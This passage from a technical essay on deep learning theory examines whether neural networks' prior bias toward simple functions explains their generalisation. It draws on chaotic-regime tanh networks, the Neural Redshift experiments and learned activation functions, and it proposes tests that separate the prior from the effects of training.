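|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_w = 1$, strong simplicity bias | no multiplier | multiply by 34 |
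| $\sigma_w = 8$, weak simplicity bias | divide by 34 | no multiplier |

The multiplier does not change the prior over Boolean functions, so both networks in a row have the same prior. If the prior causes the extra errors, both networks with $\sigma_w = 8$ should generalise badly on simple targets and both with $\sigma_w = 1$ should generalise well. If the size of the outputs causes them, the errors should depend on the column instead. If the two causes interact as Kumar and colleagues' account suggests, the network with $\sigma_w = 8$ and small outputs should regain at least some of the lost accuracy. The learning rate would need to be tuned separately for each network, because the multiplier also changes the gradients. The results should also include how much the tangent kernel changes during training.

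An output multiplier does not alter the balance between the hidden layers. To vary that balance as well, one could keep the weights at standard size and place the factor $\sigma_w$ in front of each layer, as in Yang and Salman's formula. The initial functions are the same as with large weights, but at the same learning rate each SGD step changes the effective weights $\sigma_w^2$ times as much, or 64 times at $\sigma_w = 8$. This would test whether the chaotic network fails because its hidden layers change too little during training.

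A final test could compare trained networks with random, untrained ones that happen to fit the training data. With 16 training inputs, a network drawn from a nearly uniform prior fits all the labels about once in $2^{16}$ (65,536) draws. The $10^8$ draws that Mingard and colleagues made at each setting would thus contain roughly 1,500 perfect fits, and more if the prior favours the target. Their errors on the other 112 inputs would show what the prior alone predicts. If trained networks with $\sigma_w = 8$ made the same errors at both output sizes, the prior would be enough to explain them. If they made clearly fewer, training would be adding a bias that the prior lacks, and if they made more, the size of the weights would be causing further harm.

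## Have networks without the bias generalised well, and would that refute the explanation?

Researchers have trained many networks that lack a strong simplicity bias, and some of them generalise well. In the published cases closest to a counterexample, though, either the target was complex or nobody had shown that the prior was nearly uniform. These networks show that the bias is not universal and does not always help, but they do not show that a network can learn simple targets well without it.

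### What a counterexample needs

To count against the prior-based account, a network has to meet three conditions:

1. Its prior is close to uniform on the inputs that matter, such as natural photographs in the case of image recognition.
2. The target is simple by a measure chosen in advance.
3. A single network reaches good test accuracy after ordinary training.

A good test is to compare trained networks with random ones that happen to fit the training set. If the random networks get about half of the other inputs wrong and the trained ones make few errors, the bias must come from training. Requiring random networks to produce every function with exactly equal probability would be too strict, because a tiny correlation between outputs can make constant functions trillions of times as likely while hardly affecting other targets.

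To refute the explanation, networks without the bias would have to generalise well on a simple target, because the explanation only concerns simple data. They would also have to do so individually, because the average of very many networks can be right even when each network's accuracy is close to chance.

### What makes random networks simple or complex

The broadest survey of random networks is *Neural Redshift*, by Damien Teney, Armand Nicolicioiu and colleagues. They drew random weights for fully connected networks with two inputs, evaluated each network on a 64 × 64 grid and treated the outputs as a greyscale picture. A simple function gives a smooth picture, and a complex one looks like noise. Their main measure of complexity is the average frequency in the picture's Fourier decomposition,

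$$C(f) = \frac{\sum_k |\tilde f(k)|\,\lVert k\rVert}{\sum_k |\tilde f(k)|},$$

where $\tilde f(k)$ is the size of the component with frequency $k$.

| Lowers complexity | Little effect | Raises complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activations | Width | Tanh, Gaussian and sine activations |
| Small weights | Size of the bias terms | Large weights |
| Layer normalisation | | Depth |
| Residual connections | | Multiplying internal signals together |

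The effects of depth and weight size depend on the activation function. ReLU networks stayed simple at every depth and weight size tested. Networks with smooth activations similar to ReLU, such as GELU, became slightly more complex as depth or weights increased, and tanh, Gaussian and sine networks became much more complex. Layer normalisation removed the effect of weight size for every activation. Residual connections kept complexity low at any depth, because the input can bypass the nonlinear layers.

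The same components matter in a transformer, the architecture behind language models. The team generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from untrained copies of GPT-2, each with new random weights. The sequences were fairly compressible. Replacing the model's GELU activations with tanh or sine made them less compressible, while replacing them with ReLU made them more compressible.

The team also built a network with no preference among frequencies. It has one hidden layer of sine units, each with a fixed frequency, and training adjusts only the height and phase of each wave. After training on 40% of a photograph's pixels, the network reproduced those pixels perfectly, but its predictions for the others looked random. This result is expected from a flat prior. But because its frequencies are fixed, the network cannot learn new features, so training had little chance to supply the missing bias.

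### Networks suited to complex targets

If generalisation depends on a match between network and target, a network biased toward complex functions should do better on a complex target. *Neural Redshift* tested this on modular arithmetic. The network receives several integers from 0 to 15 and must output 1 if their sum modulo $M$ is at most $M/2$. With smaller $M$, the correct label changes more often as the sum grows, so the target has a higher frequency.

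Four-layer ReLU networks solved the task for $M = 10$, but for $M = 7$ and $M = 4$ they fitted the training data and failed on new inputs. The team then trained tanh, Gaussian and sine networks, multiplying each unit's sum by a constant before the activation. This changes the prior as larger weights would, but leaves the weights at their usual size. With a well-chosen multiplier, some of these networks solved all three versions, and the best multiplier was larger for the higher-frequency targets.

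In a second experiment, each image contained a simple clue and a more complex one. A handwritten digit appeared next to a grey band, which was brighter for higher digits. Networks with small multipliers relied on the brightness. Networks learned the digit best at an intermediate multiplier and did worse at larger ones, especially with sine activations.

The decline at large multipliers also bears on whether the prior or the size of the weights harms generalisation. The team used Adam, so the weights could change by a similar proportion at every multiplier, which makes it harder to attribute the decline to weights that barely change.

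In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues used an algorithm to design the activation function. The algorithm represents the function as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trains a new network with the function fixed, and an outer loop then adjusts the points to reduce error on held-out examples. The finished function can replace ReLU in later training runs.

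| Task | Learned activations compared with ReLU |
|---|---|
| Classifying images in four standard collections | Almost no gain |
| Predicting the same class labels as numbers | Clear gain |
| 16 datasets of tabular data | Gain that closed the gap to decision trees |
| Images with a simple and a complex clue | Could steer the network toward either clue |
| 22 algorithmic tasks, such as modular addition | Average score of 61.5% instead of 19.9% |

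The last score compares accuracy with the best result on the task for tasks that ReLU networks could not solve, and compares speed of learning for those they could. The 61.5% is for a single activation learned on all 22 tasks together. Activations learned on one task averaged 54.0% across all the tasks, and the worst of them scored 22.2%, slightly above ReLU. On addition modulo 27, the learned activation reached high test accuracy about ten times as fast as ReLU.

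Teney and colleagues tested whether complexity explained the gains by measuring how much each trained network's output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples. Networks with more complex functions were more accurate when they had to predict class labels as numbers, but complexity and accuracy were unrelated in ordinary classification. On tabular data, the best level of complexity differed between datasets.

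The best amount of simplicity bias can differ even within image classification. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted CLIP, a family of large models trained to match images with text. Making the models simpler improved accuracy on images unlike the fine-tuning data, but more complex models better resisted adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an image slightly to cause an error. Because the models were pretrained, these comparisons are evidence about how useful simplicity is, not about the prior over functions.

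### Why a gain on a complex target fits the account

These results contradict the claim that simplicity always helps, but a prior-based account does not depend on that claim. By Bayes' rule, a network learns a target easily if its prior gives high probability to functions that agree with the target. If the target has a high frequency, a prior that favours high-frequency functions should do better than one that favours smooth functions.

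A flatter prior would not produce gains of this kind. Suppose an ideal complexity measure runs from 0 to 127 bits, with $2^K$ functions at each level $K$. A prior that gives equal probability to every level assigns each function of complexity $K$ a probability of

$$P(f) = \frac{2^{-K}}{128} = 2^{-(K+7)}.$$

A uniform prior would give each function probability $2^{-128}$. The biased prior therefore favours every function below 121 bits, and makes even the most complex functions only 64 times less likely than the uniform prior does. A learner that follows a uniform prior gets half of the unseen inputs wrong on any target. A network that generalises on modular addition must therefore have a strong bias toward functions like it, whether from the prior or from training. The activations that Teney and colleagues learned for modular addition look like sine waves with a frequency that depends on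 the modulus, so their algorithm replaced the simplicity bias with a different bias.

Modular addition is complex in the sense that it has a high frequency, but its Kolmogorov complexity is low because a very short program can compute it. ReLU networks have difficulty with it, which is evidence against describing their bias as a general preference for short descriptions. The results on five-bit functions are also evidence against this description, since some compressible targets were hard to learn.

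The formal version of the theory in *Neural Redshift* states that, of two architectures, the one whose preferred complexity is closer to the target's will generalise better. Read literally, this conflicts with the paper's own results, because some activations failed on modular arithmetic even with a tuned multiplier. The paper's discussion acknowledges that matching complexity helps but is not enough. In a prior-based account, generalisation depends on how much probability the prior gives to the particular functions that fit the data, and a single complexity score captures this only roughly.

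### The closest candidates

| Networks | Source | Near-uniform prior? | Simple target? | Good test accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh, $\sigma_w = 8$, on Boolean functions | Mingard and colleagues | No, though most draws are complex | Yes | No |
| Deep chaotic convolutional networks on images | Xiao and colleagues | Nearly flat NTK, prior not measured | Fairly | No |
| Sine with large first-layer weights on images | Mehta and colleagues | Nearly flat kernel | Fairly | No |
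| ResNet-9 with large weights on images | Das and colleagues | No | Fairly | Yes, with a tuned recipe |
| Tanh, Gaussian and sine on modular arithmetic | *Neural Redshift* | Not shown | Not by frequency | Yes, for some |
| Fixed sine waves on a photograph | *Neural Redshift* | Uniform over frequencies | Fairly | No |
| Wavelet-like activations on images | Teney and colleagues | Not shown | Fairly | Yes |

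None of these networks meets all three conditions. The wavelet-like activations are the least certain case. The search found them when it started from a flat line instead of ReLU, and they classified images about as well as ReLU did. Teney and colleagues report the complexity of trained networks, from which we can't tell whether the prior was uniform. But the search selected these activations for their accuracy on held-out images, so they probably have some useful bias.

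Another possible counterexample comes from Mingard and colleagues' additional runs on 128-bit inputs (their main experiment used seven bits). Tanh networks with large $\sigma_w$ began to learn to copy the first input bit once they had enough data. Under a uniform prior, no amount of data would help, but the prior of such a network is not quite uniform, and a rough calculation suggests that the remaining bias is enough to explain the learning.

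Take a very wide network with ten hidden layers, $\sigma_w = 8$, no bias terms and inputs of ±1. Each layer multiplies a small correlation by about 0.70, so after ten layers about 2.8% of the variance is still at degree 1, spread evenly over the 128 bits. For randomly chosen inputs, the rest acts almost like independent noise. If all $n$ training labels equal the first bit, the posterior probability of a coefficient $w$ on that bit is roughly proportional to

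$$F\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right)^{n} e^{-w^2/2\lambda}, \qquad \lambda \approx \frac{0.028}{128}, \quad s \approx 0.99,$$

where $F$ is again the normal distribution function. At the most probable $w$, a single network gets a fraction $F(w/s)$ of new inputs right. That comes to about 56% with 1,024 examples, 68% with 4,096 and 85% with 16,384. The prior thus predicts the gradual learning that the experiment found, without any help from training.

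The experiments on chaotic tanh and sine networks mostly stopped training once the networks fit the training data perfectly, so long training with weight decay is largely untested. If such training did lead to good generalisation, one would have to check whether the weights had shrunk into a range where random networks are simple. One way to check is to shuffle the trained weights within each layer, as *Neural Redshift* did, which keeps their sizes but destroys the learned connections. ReLU networks trained on a detailed photograph became simple again after shuffling, whereas tanh, Gaussian and sine networks kept some of their complexity. A chaotic network that generalised well after long training would be a more convincing counterexample if it still computed complex functions after shuffling.

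### Universal and conditional claims

Yang and Salman disagree with Louis's group partly about which claim is at stake. The universal claim is that all neural networks have a prior biased toward simple functions. The conditional claim is that networks which generalise well on simple data have such a prior. An untrained network without the bias is enough to refute the universal claim, but refuting the conditional one takes a network that lacks the bias and still generalises well on simple data after training.

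Yang and Salman are right that the bias is not universal. Their kernel eigenvalues, the tanh samples from Louis's group and the random networks in *Neural Redshift* all support this. These results don't contradict the conditional claim, because they don't measure how well the unbiased networks learn.

Louis's group has not always distinguished between the claims. The title of the 2019 paper by Mingard and colleagues states without qualification that neural networks are biased toward Boolean functions with low entropy, meaning lopsided tables. In the text, they mention exceptions. A perceptron without a bias term on inputs of ±1 always has a balanced table, which they call a "singular result" of the perceptron's symmetries. They attribute Yang and Salman's uniform prior to settings deep in the chaotic regime and think ReLU networks most likely cannot reach such a prior. In 2025 Mingard and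 colleagues called the network with $\sigma_w = 8$ "artefactual", but they also used it to test their account.

The evidence for the conditional claim comes from tests of networks without the bias. Chaotic tanh networks generalised worse on simple targets, and the network of fixed sine waves did not generalise at all. ReLU networks that have the bias and generalise well are also consistent with the claim, but they are a weak test of it.

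### Is it ad hoc to call the chaotic regime unusual?

The conditional claim led to a new prediction that networks in the chaotic regime should generalise worse on simple targets, with the gap closing as targets become more complex. Both parts could have failed, but they held in the later experiments. A critic could still object that Louis's group found an exception to its theory and then declared it irrelevant, but the reply was not ad hoc, because it did more than protect the theory.

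The reply is also not circular, because whether a network is chaotic depends on the slope of its correlation map, which one can calculate before training and without looking at test accuracy.

I think this answers the charge that the explanation is ad hoc, but the successful prediction of a drop in accuracy is weaker support than it may seem. Xiao and colleagues had already derived poor generalisation in deep chaotic networks from the NTK, without appealing to simple functions, so the drop does not favour one explanation over the other. The prediction about the complexity of the functions that trained networks find was more distinctive, and it was approximately right at $\sigma_w = 8$, where the prior implied functions more complex than the target.

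The reply would be circular if it relied only on which networks practitioners use. Practitioners keep networks that perform well, so a survey of popular networks could not show why those networks perform well.

### Have practitioners selected the bias?

*Neural Redshift* includes this selection in its explanation. ReLU, residual connections and layer normalisation all favour simple functions, and the paper suggests that they became popular because researchers collectively searched for architectures that work on real data. On this view, the networks in common use generalise because of a simplicity bias that they have as a result of this search.

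The later work with learned activations offers some support. When the algorithm started from ReLU and optimised for image classification, it ended at a smooth curve much like GELU, which practitioners had already adopted. So it found little room for improvement near the popular choices. But when it started from a flat line, it found a very different activation that worked about as well, which shows that the popular choices are not the only good ones.

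Practitioners could also have avoided the chaotic regime because deep networks are hard to train there, a problem that *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) discusses. This reason would apply even if chaotic settings did not harm generalisation. Residual connections and layer normalisation likewise have well-known numerical benefits, so their popularity is consistent with selection for a simplicity bias but is not strong evidence of it.

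Practice is also more varied than the reply implies. People who train networks to represent a single image often use sine activations, because ReLU networks blur fine detail. *Neural Redshift* argues that the careful initialisation these networks need sets their preferred complexity to the frequencies typical of natural images, which supports the idea that practitioners match the bias to the task. These networks have a weaker preference for low frequencies, but they are not the deep chaotic networks that Yang and Salman studied.

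### If training could rescue a uniform start

If some method regularly made networks with a nearly uniform prior generalise well on simple targets, the conditional claim would be false, and so would the proportionality premise for those networks. The same method might also be helping ordinary ReLU networks, so it would take further evidence to show that their prior is the main cause of their good generalisation. A single exception would show only that a prior biased towards simplicity is not always necessary for generalising well.

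Even if networks without the bias regularly generalised well, that would not show that the prior has no effect in ordinary networks. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues found that networks can generalise when a search without gradients picks weights that fit the training data. *Neural Redshift* reports that this result still holds with squared error in place of cross-entropy, but not when the network of fixed sine waves replaces the usual one. Where the result holds, the architecture provides the bias without gradient descent. The architecture and gradient descent might then each be enough for good generalisation, and telling which matters more would require cases where they favour different functions.

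Grokking comes close to such a case. In experiments by Teney and colleagues, ReLU networks on algorithmic tasks either never generalised or did so long after fitting the training data. The networks that eventually generalised had reached functions that their prior presumably disfavours, so training can overcome an unhelpful bias, but slowly and unreliably. Replacing ReLU with learned activations largely removed the delay, so the architecture still mattered.

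A weaker form of the explanation might survive if it referred to the weights that training reaches instead of those at initialisation. *Neural Redshift* reports preliminary experiments in which ReLU networks were trained on high-frequency waves and then on lower-frequency ones. The networks kept some high-frequency components at first but lost them with enough further training. A network's initial weights may therefore matter less than which functions are common among the weights it passes through. If a chaotic network generalised only after its weights had moved into a region dominated by simple functions, the bias of that region could still explain the result, although the move itself would also need an explanation.

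Mingard and colleagues write that SGD may add useful biases of its own, probably enables feature learning, and likely accounts for much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4. They treat these effects as improvements to a network that already generalises. A training recipe that took networks from chance to high accuracy would not fit that description, because it would explain why the networks generalise at all.
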